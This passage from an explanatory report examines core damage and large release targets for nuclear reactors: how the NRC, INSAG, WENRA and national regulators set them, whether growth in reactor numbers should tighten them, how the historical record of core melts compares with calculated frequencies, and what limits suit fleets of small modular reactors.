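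| NRC staff, 1978 | 1 in 200 years | 500 (US) | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Weinberg | 1 in 100 years | 10,000 (world) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 450 | 1 in 45,000 |
| MIT | 1 in 50 years | 800 on average (world) | 1 in 40,000 | 450 | 1 in 22,500 |

The first two rows count serious releases, while the last two count core damage. In every row, the smaller fleet allows a limit about 2 to 22 times looser. With 100 reactors, the original reasoning in WASH-1270 would have allowed each one a failed scram once in a million years. The NRC staff proposed the same limit in 1978, for other reasons.

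The forecasts were wrong, but this doesn't refute the reasoning. A regulator has to set a limit before knowing how many reactors companies will build. If the forecast is too high, companies spend money on safety measures that the actual number of reactors does not require. If it is too low, the country has reactors that are less safe than it wants, may run for 60 years and are difficult to improve later. Proske, in *Safety Targets for Probabilistic Safety Analysis for Swiss Nuclear Power Plants*, concludes from Swiss experience that operators can improve old plants only to a limited extent.

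An error in the assumed accident rate can matter even more than an error in the assumed number of reactors. Proske back-calculates that the world's reactors together had a core damage frequency close to one a year in the 1970s. If that is right, a fleet of fewer than 500 reactors then had about four times as many expected core damage accidents a year as Weinberg's 5,000 reactors would have had at the rate he used. Lowering the accident rate of the existing reactors would have reduced total risk far more than any plausible limit on their number.

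The growth argument has become relevant again because more than 20 countries pledged in December 2023, at the UN climate conference in Dubai, to work towards tripling the world's nuclear capacity by 2050. The MIT figures give a rough idea of what this means for accidents, if new reactors are about as large as existing ones:

| Fleet | Expected time between core damage accidents |
|---|---|
| 400 reactors at 1 in 10,000 | 25 years |
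| 1,200 reactors at 1 in 10,000 | 8 years |
| 400 old reactors at 1 in 10,000 and 800 new ones at 1 in 100,000 | 21 years |
| 1,200 new reactors at 1 in 100,000 | 83 years |

If new reactors are ten times as safe as old ones, tripling the fleet while the old ones keep running increases the yearly risk by only 20%. The old reactors then make up a third of the fleet but account for five-sixths of the expected accidents. Retiring or improving them would therefore reduce total risk much more than an even stricter limit for new reactors.

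## What core damage targets do new reactors face, and why are they stricter?

The MIT group based its core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year on how many reactors the world might build. Many regulators use the same figure for new reactors but reached it differently. In the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme (MDEP), nuclear regulators from several countries compared their rules. According to MDEP's *The Structure and Application of High Level Safety Goals* (2011), most countries wanted new light-water reactors, the most common type, to have a core damage frequency of no more than 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year and a large release frequency of no more than 1 in a million. The large release frequency is the estimated number of times per reactor-year that a large amount of radioactive material escapes. For existing reactors, the usual core damage figure is ten times higher,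 at 1 in 10,000.

Regulators set stricter targets for new reactors mostly because they thought designers could make a new reactor safer than one that was already running. Growth in the number of reactors played a much smaller part in their reasoning than in MIT's.

### From a neighbour's risk to core damage

The safety goals that the NRC adopted in 1986 start from the risk to people who live near a plant, whereas WASH-1270 started from a tolerable number of accidents for the whole country. One goal is that nuclear plants should not add significantly to any individual's risk of death or illness. The other is that their risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of competing ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to society's other risks.

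MDEP describes the two numerical objectives behind these goals:

- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of dying soon after a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of dying from a cancer caused by the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk of dying from cancers with other causes.

At American death rates from the early 1980s, this means a risk of at most 1 in 2 million a year of prompt death and 1 in 500,000 a year of cancer death.

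To check a plant against these objectives, analysts have to estimate the weather, the evacuation and the radiation doses around it. The NRC therefore also uses two simpler figures for existing reactors, a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 and a large release frequency of 1 in 100,000. They are linked to a neighbour's risk by a chain of probabilities:

risk of prompt death = core damage frequency × chance that a large release follows × chance that the release kills the neighbour.

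Suppose a reactor has a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000, and one core damage accident in ten leads to a large release. The reactor then meets the first objective if a large release kills an average neighbour no more than 5% of the time:

0.0001 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0000005, or 1 in 2 million.

Many other combinations give the same result. If the containment, the strong building around the reactor, holds in 99 accidents out of 100 instead of nine out of ten, the core can melt ten times as often without extra risk to the neighbours. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards observed, in a letter attached to *Modifications to the Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Callan, 1998), that the health objectives alone could allow a core damage frequency above 1 in 1,000 per year. A hundred reactors at that rate would have a core damage accident every ten years on average.

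The committee didn't want to allow this. It recommended keeping 1 in 10,000 and making it a fundamental goal alongside the health objectives. Shirley Jackson, who chaired the NRC at the time, saw arguments on both sides. In favour, the NRC already treated the figure as fundamental in practice, and the figure reflected the principle of *defence in depth*, having several layers of protection so that safety does not depend on any one. Against, several operating plants did not meet it by their own estimates, and it was harder to justify than the health objectives, which the NRC had derived from risks that people already face. So even the looser figure for existing reactors is stricter than protecting the neighbours' health seems to require.

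These calculations do not include the number of reactors. Callan notes that the NRC uses the risk to an average individual even for its societal risk objective, whereas its cost-benefit analyses add up the harm to everyone within 50 miles. The goal of not adding significantly to society's other risks could in principle limit the total risk, but MDEP reports that American plants that meet the individual goal would automatically meet the societal one. That may be true of deaths, but the number of core damage accidents can still rise with the number of plants.

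### A tenfold improvement at the design stage

The stricter target for new reactors comes from the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the IAEA. INSAG published a set of safety principles in 1988, two years after the Chernobyl accident, and revised them in the IAEA's *Basic Safety Principles for Nuclear Power Plants* (1999). The revised version sets a target for existing plants of less than about one case of severe core damage in 10,000 reactor-years. It adds that applying all of INSAG's principles and proposed improvements to future plants could achieve a stricter goal of no more than one case in 100,000 reactor-years.

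INSAG based its target for new reactors on what designers could achieve, not on a tolerable number of accidents or an assumed number of reactors. It expected designers to consider severe accidents systematically from the start. They could make plants simpler and easier to inspect, reduce common-cause failures, give operators better controls, and rely more on passive features, which need little or no outside power or human action. Many of these changes are much easier to make during design than after a plant is built.

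For existing plants, INSAG thought good preparation for severe accidents could make large releases at least ten times rarer than core damage. A plant exactly at its core damage target would then have at most about one large release per 100,000 reactor-years. For future plants, INSAG wanted designers to "practically eliminate" accidents that could cause large early releases, which means making them physically impossible or having very good grounds for believing they are extremely unlikely.

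### What individual countries ask for

MDEP gives these figures for new reactors as of January 2011, and some of the rules may have changed since then.

| Country | Core damage per reactor-year | Releases per reactor-year | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million (large release, AP1000 design) | Guidance for the regulator's decisions |
| France | 1 in 100,000 | Large early releases practically eliminated | Objective in technical guidelines for new pressurized water reactors |
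| Finland | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million (more than 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137) | Design objective that applicants for a construction licence have to address |
| Canada | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million (more than 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137) | Safety goal for new designs |
| United Kingdom | None | 1 in 10,000 (limit) and 1 in 1 million (objective) for a dose above 1,000 millisieverts off the site | Regulator's policy, generally without legal force |

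Finland and Canada set their release limits at the same amount of caesium-137, a radioactive substance that can make land unusable for a long time, but Finland tolerates such a release only half as often. The American health objectives do not cover contaminated land, a gap that the NRC's staff recognised after Chernobyl.

Britain has two figures because its regulator distinguishes between risks that people will barely tolerate and risks that hardly concern them. New plants should meet the looser figure, called a limit. Below it, operators must keep reducing the risk unless the time, trouble and money needed would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Below the stricter figure, the regulator would rather spend its time on other risks, but the operator's duty continues. HSE derived these levels mainly from death rates in Britain, including road deaths.

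Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission also started from individual risk. In 2003 it proposed safety goals based on the average risk of death for people living within a certain distance of a nuclear facility, and in 2006 it added performance goals for reactors. It planned to use the safety goals first to judge regulation as a whole, and to apply them to particular plants only after gaining experience.

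### Why Western Europe chose words over numbers

The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) wanted new reactors in its member countries to be safer than existing ones, but it could not agree on a number. WENRA's *Safety Objectives for New Power Reactors* (2009) instead sets out seven objectives in words. Three of them cover the prevention and consequences of accidents:

- The plant should have fewer abnormal events, and those that do occur should be less likely to develop into accidents.
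- Accidents that do not melt the core should have little or no effect outside the plant, and core damage should be as rare as designers can reasonably make it.
- Core melt accidents that would cause early or large releases should be practically eliminated. Any other core melt should require only limited protection of the public, with no permanent relocation and no emergency evacuation beyond the plant's immediate surroundings.

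The remaining objectives are to keep the layers of defence independent, coordinate safety with security, limit routine radiation and waste, and manage safety well from the design stage.

WENRA set out its expectations in words rather than as a number, partly so that European citizens could understand them. Some member countries already used a core damage target of 1 in 100,000 for new reactors, but WENRA recorded two arguments against a common numerical target. Some countries believed that a few of their existing reactors already met it, in which case it would hardly push designers to improve. Countries also calculated core damage frequency in different ways, so two identical reactors could get different results.

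The second argument is strong if the number is meant to decide whether a company gets a licence, but weaker if it only helps engineers find a design's weak points. WENRA accepted the second use and considered national targets a useful basis for technical discussions with applicants. It also warned that a very low calculated probability is not enough to show that an accident is practically eliminated. Designers should still make any further reasonable improvements.

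### The American refusal

The US nuclear industry adopted 1 in 100,000 as its own goal. The NRC's staff wanted to use it too, but the commissioners who head the agency refused.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, included the figure in its requirements for the next generation of reactors as an "investment protection goal". If the core is damaged, the owner can lose the whole plant even if the containment holds and nobody outside is hurt, so a company has a financial reason to want a lower frequency of core damage than the neighbours' health requires. General Electric committed to the same figure for its Advanced Boiling Water Reactor. Combustion Engineering proposed similar goals for its design, and Westinghouse said it was committed to meeting the industry's goals.

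The NRC's commissioners also expected new designs to perform better in severe accidents than the same companies' earlier designs, and unanimously reaffirmed this in December 1989. But they told the staff not to turn the goals of EPRI or the manufacturers into requirements, as their secretary recorded in the memo *Resolution Process for Severe Accident Issues on Evolutionary Light Water Reactors* (Chilk, 1989).

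The staff had meanwhile recommended a target of 1 in 100,000 for future standardized plants. They repeated the proposal in January 1990 in *Evolutionary Light Water Reactor (LWR) Certification Issues* (SECY-90-016), Taylor (1990). They considered the stricter figure consistent with the 1986 safety goals. The NRC's lawyers were concerned that if the staff could demand more than the regulations required, other parties in a licensing case might claim the same right.

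The advisory committee (ACRS) objected in April in *Evolutionary Light Water Reactor Certification Issues* (1990). It accepted that companies might set themselves tighter standards but did not think the NRC should require them. It argued that the NRC, through its safety goals, had decided to regulate to an adequate level of safety and "not to the highest level that is possible".

Two members, Harold Lewis and James Carroll, made this point more sharply. They wrote that any stricter goal is consistent with a looser one, so the staff could use its argument to tighten the rules "more or less at will". They wanted the safety goals to settle how safe is safe enough. This is a good objection to the staff's reasoning, but it doesn't show that 1 in 10,000 is the right limit. The same committee later acknowledged that the health objectives could justify a much looser figure.

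The commissioners decided in June 1990 that 1 in 10,000 was a very useful benchmark for judging regulations on accident prevention, but not a requirement (Chilk, 1990, *Implementation of the Safety Goals*, the first of two memos). They considered the results of probabilistic risk assessments too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. They wanted the same benchmarks for current and future reactors of the same general type. They applauded the industry's goal of 1 in 100,000 but would not base new requirements on it.

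Eleven days later, the commissioners answered SECY-90-016 directly. According to Chilk (1990), in *Evolutionary Light Water Reactor (LWR) Certification Issues*, four of the five rejected a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 for advanced designs. The fifth, Commissioner Rogers, supported it as a design target but not as an absolute condition for approval, and wanted companies to show they had taken reasonable steps to reach it.

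The commissioners were much more willing to demand specific improvements. In the same memo, they approved an extra power source of a different design in case a plant loses its normal supply, better fire protection, and a system to lower the pressure in the reactor so that molten fuel cannot burst out. They also wanted a second, different shutdown system, unless the manufacturer could show that a failed emergency shutdown would not have unacceptable consequences. Some of these measures went beyond existing regulations, so new American reactors faced stricter equipment requirements even though the core damage benchmark stayed the same.

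The commissioners' other numbers also pushed designers towards the figure they had rejected. They wanted a large release less than once in a million reactor-years, and they accepted a 1 in 10 chance of containment failure after core damage as a basis for guidance. Combined with the benchmark for core damage, this gives

0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.00001,

or one containment failure in 100,000 reactor-years. If every containment failure caused a large release, that would be ten times too many. The reactor would need either a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 or a containment that fails only once in 100 core damage accidents.

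However, not every failure has to count as a large release, and the commissioners had not yet agreed on what "large" meant. The staff eventually gave up developing the guideline. According to Callan, they concluded in 1993 that a limit of 1 in a million would always be significantly stricter than the health objectives. The NRC still used the figure when it certified Westinghouse's AP1000. It expected the design to have a core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 and a large release frequency below 1 in a million, even if only its safety systems worked.

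### Which reasons did they give?

Regulators and their advisers gave several reasons for wanting safer new reactors. Of the main texts, only the IAEA's *Development of safety principles for the design of future nuclear power plants* (1995) clearly gives growth in the number of reactors as a reason. A series of expert groups prepared it after a conference on the future of nuclear safety.

| Text | Better design is possible | Lessons from experience | Public confidence | More reactors |
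|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC decisions, 1989–1990 | Yes | Yes | As a reason for having safety goals | No |
| IAEA experts, 1995 | Yes | Yes | Indirectly | Yes |
| INSAG principles, IAEA, 1999 | Yes, as the basis for the number | Yes | Yes | In passing |
| WENRA, 2009 | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Of the four reasons, only the possibility of better design directly supports a particular number. INSAG uses it to explain the figure of 1 in 100,000, and the French guidelines similarly expect stronger layers of defence to bring the core melt frequency below that level. WENRA gives the example of a containment that can cope with a molten core for a long time, which most existing reactors lack and designers have to plan from the start. But the American dispute made clear that a regulator shouldn't necessarily require a safer reactor just because engineers can build one.

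The case for stricter targets rests partly on experience. The IAEA experts noted that industries generally become safer as they mature, and thought new designs should incorporate what operators and researchers had learned. The NRC expected manufacturers to address the problems that the Three Mile Island accident had exposed. When INSAG revised its principles in 1999, the world's reactors had run for about 8,700 reactor-years, up from 4,600 in 1988.

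INSAG also mentions "great public concern" about nuclear safety. It believed nuclear power's record was good compared with other ways of producing electricity, but still thought the industry was right to respond by making accidents rarer and less harmful. The NRC instead hoped that a clear statement of what was safe enough would reassure people about the plants already running, which is a reason to state a goal but not necessarily to tighten it.

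The IAEA experts' concern for the public was more practical. Many countries wanted to be able to show that even a severe accident would not require rapid evacuation or permanent resettlement beyond the plant's immediate surroundings. People can live near such a plant more easily and with simpler emergency plans.

The second of the IAEA experts' three reasons is growth. They wanted to keep the public's risk from nuclear power at its current low level even if the number of reactors increased greatly. If "risk" here means total risk, this is the constant-total rule. But the experts did not use it to calculate anything. They did not forecast the number of reactors, and they took the figure of 1 in 100,000 from INSAG as an example. A tenfold lower core damage frequency would offset a tenfold larger fleet once the old reactors had closed, but nothing suggests that they chose the factor of ten for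 this purpose.

In 1999, INSAG came close to arguing that each reactor must be safer because there will be more of them. It noted that companies might build new reactors "in significant numbers" over the next 20 years and treated the new designs as an occasion to set additional objectives, but it did not say that the growing number was the reason.

Later events also suggest that growth was a minor reason. The large expansion did not come, yet most countries still used a target of 1 in 100,000 in 2011. In 1978, by contrast, the NRC's staff cited a smaller forecast when it proposed relaxing the limit for failed scrams. That countries kept the target is weak evidence, since a regulator may keep a strict target simply because manufacturers can meet it.

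None of the national targets in the first table changes with the number of reactors. The closest thing to automatic tightening is the rule, in Britain and in WENRA's objectives, that designers and operators should reduce risk as far as is reasonable. An improvement that costs €100 million to develop works out at €50 million per reactor in a fleet of two and €2 million in a fleet of 50, so a larger fleet can make more improvements reasonable.

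## Do reactors meet their core damage targets?

Owners calculate that nearly all operating American reactors meet the benchmark of one core damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years, and new designs do much better than the stricter figure of one per 100,000. Core melts have happened more often than calculated, but how much more often depends on which accidents and reactors one counts.

### Calculated frequencies

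In a probabilistic risk assessment, analysts list events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe, and work out which further failures would then lead to core damage. They estimate how often each part fails and add up the frequencies of all the accident sequences. Proske describes one Swiss model with 212 starting events, 1,800 components and about 10,000 pages of documentation.

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) collects results for 61 American reactors for the NRC. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) lists figures from companies that hoped to build reactors in India. The figures for Japan come from *A Proposed Hierarchical Safety Goal Framework for Japan* (Zheng, Narukawa and colleagues, 2026).

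| Reactors | Calculated core damage frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| 61 American reactors in operation | 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000, with a mean of 1 in 20,000 |
| Japanese reactors | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| New designs, range given by the NRC's researchers | 1 in 25 million to 1 in 500,000 |
| EPR (Areva, France) | 1 in 1.4 million |
| AP1000 (Westinghouse, United States) | 1 in 2 million |
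| VVER at Kudankulam, India (Rosatom, Russia) | 1 in 10 million |

If the American mean is right, the whole American fleet has a core damage accident about once in 200 years.

The figures do not all cover the same dangers. The American ones include fires, floods and earthquakes, but cover only accidents that begin while the reactor is producing power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission excluded sabotage and terrorism even from its very broad study of a two-reactor plant. For earthquakes, the *AP1000 Design Control Document* uses a margin analysis, which examines how the plant would withstand shaking up to about one and two-thirds times as strong as its design earthquake. Such an analysis does not require an estimate of how often an earthquake would damage the core. Raju could not find the assessment behind the Kudankulam figure.

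The assessment of a small modular reactor, the BWRX-300, is at an earlier stage. GE Vernova has analysed faults inside the plant in all operating states, and fires, floods, earthquakes, high winds and dropped loads at full power. It concludes that the overall risk is low, but the analysis is only as detailed as a design still in development allows.

Even a broad assessment is uncertain. In full-scope American studies from the 1980s, the upper end of the 90% range was typically about ten times the lower end, or more. The ranges mostly reflect uncertainty about inputs, such as how often a pump fails, and leave out accidents that the analysts didn't think of.

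Shared causes of failure are especially easy to underestimate. Raju gives the example of Fukushima, where the 2011 tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators at once. If each generator had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, exactly 12 would fail in the same year about once in 85 billion years.

### Counting core melts

Researchers disagree about what to count, and how, when they divide the number of core melts by the number of reactor-years. Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, counted four core-melt accidents at power reactors in 14,766 reactor-years up to the end of 2011, or one in about 3,700 reactor-years. They left out experimental and military reactors and treated Fukushima, where three reactors melted down, as one accident. Their 95% interval is wide, from one in 1,442 to one in 13,548, because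 there were so few accidents.

Raju counted eight core damage accidents in 15,247 reactor-years up to the end of 2012, or about one every 1,900 reactor-years. He counted each damaged Fukushima reactor separately and included two partial melts at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany. He left out the 1967 fuel melt at Chapelcross in Scotland, which Rose and Sweeting included.

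The world total had reached 16,097 reactor-years by the end of 2014. If it kept growing at the pace of the previous two years, it reached about 20,800 by the end of 2025. No commercial reactor has had a core melt since Fukushima, so the different counts now give these rates:

| Accidents counted | Number | Reactor-years per accident |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 3 | 6,900 |
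| The same, with three accidents at Fukushima | 5 | 4,200 |
| Raju's list, with Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 3,500 |
| Raju's list, with three accidents at Fukushima | 8 | 2,600 |
| Raju's eight, plus Chapelcross and two early American reactors | 11 | 1,900 |
| Only 1990–2025, with Fukushima as one accident | 1 | 15,700 |
| Only 1990–2025, with three accidents at Fukushima | 3 | 5,200 |

The row with 11 accidents uses a list by Thomas Cochran that Siu and colleagues cite. The list includes an experimental reactor and a demonstration breeder because both had once supplied electricity to the grid. Adding research reactors, such as the one at Chalk River in Canada whose core was damaged in 1952, would also require adding their operating time to the total.

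Raju counts Fukushima as three accidents, which is right for estimating the chance that a particular reactor melts down, because all three reactors also contributed their operating years to the total. It should count as one accident in an estimate of how often the world has a nuclear disaster. Counting one also works better for statistical tests that assume independent accidents, since a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns.

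Which accidents are counted can decide whether the world's reactors appear to meet the target for existing plants. If reactors had accidents at exactly the target rate of one per 10,000 reactor-years, we would expect about two independent accidents in 20,800 reactor-years. The chance of three or more would be about a third, so the shortest list is compatible with the target, but the chance of six or more would be only about 2%.

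The shorter list is probably the fairer comparison. Siu and colleagues use "core damage" to mean widespread fuel damage, severe enough that the radioactive material could significantly affect public health if it escaped. About 50 kilograms of fuel melted at Saint-Laurent in 1969, and fuel in a single channel melted there in 1980. Many risk assessments might not count such local melts as core damage.

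The period since 1990 looks even better. Even if every reactor had a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year, there would have been about a 15% chance of at least one accident. But this period is a favourable choice because it begins just after Chernobyl and Greifswald, and a single accident is weak evidence about the true rate.

### Have reactors become safer?

Core melts are too rare to show whether operators learn from experience, so Rose and Sweeting also looked at smaller accidents in *How safe is nuclear power?* (2016). They used lists from two other sources because the IAEA had no public list of nuclear accidents. Among the 16 relevant events in the Guardian newspaper's list, the cumulative rate stayed near one per 1,000 reactor-years after the first few hundred reactor-years. In energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool's list of 99 accidents, however, the rate fell from about 10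 per 1,000 reactor-years in 1963 to 4 in 2010.

Reporting may explain part of such differences. On Sovacool's list, the United States had about four times as many accidents per reactor-year as other countries. Rose and Sweeting could not tell whether American reactors had more accidents or whether people were more likely to hear about them.

*Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016) measures accidents by their cost instead. It covers 216 events from 1952 to 2014, including accidents at fuel factories and waste sites, and focuses on the 104 that cost at least $20 million. The rate of these events fell substantially after Chernobyl and then stayed at about 0.003 per reactor per year, or slightly more than one a year for 388 reactors. The paper notes that building many new plants could cancel out the improvement.

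They also estimated a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), an earlier analysis of 174 events by the same authors, put the period at 50 years. Such estimates depend heavily on a few cases, since Chernobyl and Fukushima account for 84% of the damage in the larger dataset. They are also based on cost, so they can't be compared directly with a core damage target.

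### Does the record refute the calculations?

Raju thought the record showed that probabilistic risk assessment was seriously flawed. He calculated how likely it was, given the accidents so far, that the true core damage frequency was as low as the manufacturers claimed. In his simplest model, every reactor has the same constant accident rate. In a more generous model, the rate falls by a factor of up to 50 as the industry gains experience. Even with the generous model and Fukushima counted as one accident, he calculated a chance of about 1 in 100 billion that the manufacturer's figure for the EPR was right.

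This result is weak evidence because it tests the claim for a new design against the record of old ones. The cap of 50 also nearly guarantees this result. If early reactors had one accident in 1,000 reactor-years, a fiftyfold improvement would bring the rate to 1 in 50,000, which is still 28 times the EPR's figure. The record shows that reactors as a group have been far less safe than manufacturers say their new designs are, but it can't show how much safer the new designs are than the old ones.

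A fairer test compares old reactors with the core damage rates calculated for them. American light-water reactors had one core damage accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. Studies from the mid-1990s put the average rate at roughly 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. At that rate, 0.38 accidents would be expected over the period, with a 32% chance of at least one. At the more recent average of 1 in 20,000, the chance is 17%. The American record therefore fits the calculations reasonably well, though a single accident is consistent with many different rates.

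George Apostolakis, then an NRC commissioner, objected to pooling reactors. Dividing accidents by reactor-years works only if the reactors are interchangeable, and he argued that they are not. In *Beware of the Assumptions* (2014), he compared this to estimating a US president's risk of assassination by pooling all presidencies. Four presidents were assassinated in 211 years, or 1.9% a year, which is about 48 times a firefighter's risk of dying at work. But this isn't a modern president's risk, because three of the four died by 1901 and much has changed since. American reactors also changed a great deal after Three Mile Island, with better operator training and more reliable emergency cooling. After Fukushima, the NRC required plants to prepare for more extreme natural events and for accidents at several reactors at once.

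Reactors also differ from each other at any given time. Siu and colleagues found more than a tenfold range among American plants, so the owner of a particular plant can learn little from an average about what to fix.

This is a good reason not to use the historical average as a modern reactor's accident rate, but the same history is also a reason to doubt the calculations. Operators and regulators made many of these changes because an accident had exposed a weakness, and today's models can include only the weaknesses that someone has already found. Siu and colleagues accept that analysts should re-examine their methods when the calculations differ greatly from the record.

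### How much experience would a target need?

A target of 1 in 100,000 is far too strict for anyone to confirm from experience. The rule of three gives the number of reactor-years without core damage that would support each claim at 95% confidence:

| Claimed core damage frequency | Accident-free reactor-years needed | Time with 450 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 67 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 670 years |
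| EPR, 1 in 1.4 million | 4.2 million | 9,400 years |
| AP1000, 1 in 2 million | 5.9 million | 13,000 years |

The world's reactors have run for 20,800 reactor-years, which would be too few to confirm a core damage rate of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year even if there had never been an accident. The roughly 6,000 reactor-years since Fukushima, all without a core melt, support only a claim of about 1 in 2,000.

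A new reactor design has almost no operating record, so Wheatley and colleagues left designs such as the EPR out of their statistics. If ten reactors of a new type each run for eight years without core damage, the rule of three excludes only rates above about 1 in 27 per reactor-year. The ten reactors would have to run for 30,000 years without core damage to confirm a rate of 1 in 100,000.

Operating experience could show much sooner that a design misses the target. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt in a design's first 1,000 reactor-years would be about 1%, so even one core melt in that period would be strong evidence that the calculated rate was too low.

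Engineers can also check parts of the model long before anyone could check the total. Pumps fail and plants lose outside power often enough to provide useful statistics, which analysts regularly use to update their models. Siu and colleagues report that early assessments relied on expert judgement to estimate how often accidents would start, and that these estimates turned out to be too high. When the NRC compared the modelled reliability of five types of safety system with their actual performance, the two agreed reasonably well for four types, and there was too little data on the fifth. Such checks work much less well for rare earthquakes or for combinations of failures missing from the model.

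A tighter target can still make reactors safer, because designers use the same calculations to decide what to improve. For example, they can compare a design with and without an extra pump. Many of the model's errors affect both versions similarly, so the comparison is more reliable than either calculated frequency alone. Siu and colleagues think new designs have such low calculated frequencies partly because their designers learned from earlier assessments.

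Whether a reactor meets its core damage target depends on the risk model, and a company can lower the calculated frequency by changing either the plant or the model's assumptions. Zheng and colleagues warn of a "curse of 10⁻⁶", in which operators consciously or unconsciously adjust their assessments to meet a very strict target. They think this is a particular danger in Japan, where the regulator comments on operators' assessments but does not rigorously verify them.

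A loose target of 1 in 10,000 would give Japanese operators no reason to improve, because their reactors already meet it easily on paper. Zheng and colleagues propose that each operator set a target below its plant's current calculated frequency, revise it every ten years and commit to physical improvements. The target would tighten over time even if the number of reactors stayed the same. The physical improvements matter most in this proposal because an inspector can confirm that a new pump has been installed, but not that the core damage frequency is 1 in 100,000.

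## Should each small reactor be safer if thousands are built?

Core damage targets apply to each reactor, whatever its size. Many small reactors that meet such a target can therefore have more accidents than a few large ones producing the same amount of electricity, as Weinberg's figures implied.

*Small modular reactors* are much smaller than most of today's power reactors, and their makers hope to build them largely in factories as standard units. *Microreactors* are smaller still. *Technical and Licensing Considerations for Micro-Reactors* (Clark, Beeny and colleagues, 2020) defines them as reactors that produce about 1 to 20 megawatts of heat, while an American statute includes anything up to 50 megawatts of electricity.

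*Regulation of Rapid High-Volume Deployable Reactors in Remote Applications* (2024), a paper from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's trade association, describes a business in which companies would deploy hundreds or thousands of very small reactors, mainly at remote industrial sites such as mines and oil fields. Each reactor would start producing energy less than 180 days after someone chose its site, and regulation would make up less than 1% of its cost.

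### One large reactor or 200 small ones

Suppose a country needs 1,000 megawatts of electricity and can build either one large reactor or 200 small ones of 5 megawatts each. Each reactor, large or small, has a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year. For the table, we assume that the reactors fail independently and that the amount of radioactive material in a reactor is proportional to its power.

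| | One reactor of 1,000 megawatts | 200 reactors of 5 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Expected core damage events a year | 0.00001 | 0.002 |
| Average time between events | 100,000 years | 500 years |
| Chance of at least one event in 40 years | 0.04% | 7.7% |
| Radioactive material in each reactor (large reactor = 1) | 1 | 0.005 |
| Events a year × material in each reactor | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |

The small reactors have 200 times as many accidents, but each involves a 200th of the material, so the two effects cancel. More generally,

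expected release a year = number of reactors × core damage frequency × material in each reactor × fraction that escapes.

Both cases have the same total amount of material in use (the number of reactors multiplied by the material in each). If their core damage frequencies are also equal, the comparison depends on the fraction of material that escapes.

If 1% of the material escapes from the large reactor on average, but 10% escapes from a small one with a lighter containment, the small reactors release ten times as much. They would need a core damage frequency of 1 in a million to make up for it. If their fuel holds the material so well that only 0.1% escapes, 1 in 10,000 would be enough.

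Small reactors may also contain more long-lived material per megawatt. Caesium-137, for example, builds up roughly in proportion to the energy the fuel has produced. Suppose the fuel in a large reactor has been in use for two years on average, while microreactors run for eight years without refuelling, so their fuel has been in use for four years on average. The microreactors would then contain about twice as much caesium-137 per megawatt as the large reactor.

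Harm doesn't always rise in proportion to the release, either. If people have to evacuate only after a release of more than 1% of the large reactor's material, a single 5-megawatt reactor can never cause an evacuation, because it contains only 0.5% as much. This favours small reactors. But if the public reacts to the number of meltdowns, as Weinberg expected, 200 small reactors with one meltdown every 500 years are much worse than one large reactor with one every 100,000 years. With 2,000 small reactors, there would be a meltdown every 50 years.

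### What should the limit count?

A regulator could set the limit per reactor, per site, per unit of energy or for the whole fleet, or limit only the radiation dose at the site fence. The next table shows what each choice means for the 200 small reactors if there are ten on each of 20 sites and they fail independently. The large reactor would just meet each frequency limit.

| Basis of the limit | Core damage frequency allowed for each small reactor | Average time between events for all 200 | Effect of doubling the number of reactors |
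|---|---|---|---|
| Per reactor | 1 in 100,000 | 500 years | Twice as many events |
| Per site | 1 in 1 million | 5,000 years | Twice as many events if they stand on new sites, no change on old ones |
| Per unit of energy | 1 in 20 million | 100,000 years | Twice as many events |
| Whole fleet | 1 in 20 million | 100,000 years | No change, because the limit tightens to 1 in 40 million |
| Dose at the fence | No limit | No limit | No limit |

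Only the fleet limit is a constant-total rule. A limit per unit of energy stops a company from being allowed more risk when it divides the same output among more reactors, but the total can still rise if the country produces more nuclear energy. Both limits are extremely strict if they count core damage events, because they would require each small reactor to have a core damage frequency of 1 in 20 million, which nobody could confirm. If they count the expected release of radioactive material instead, the required frequency is only 1 in 100,000, provided that the same fraction of the material escapes.

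Harwood, who is retired from Canada's nuclear regulator, and Khouaja argue for limits per unit of energy in *Basis for Regulatory Requirements for Design and Safety Analysis*. They object that limits per reactor ignore the size and number of reactors. A plant with ten modules could have the same minor accident in each over its life, which might expose the neighbours to ten times the dose from one accident. A small reactor may also release as much as a large one while producing far less electricity.

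But they consider the dose limit that many regulators use needlessly strict for rare accidents. The limit, typically 20 millisieverts, is the same for accidents that happen once in 100 years and for some that happen once in 100,000. They calculate that a once-in-100-years accident at this limit raises the most exposed person's yearly risk of dying from cancer by about 0.4%, while an accident a thousand times rarer raises it by a thousandth of that.

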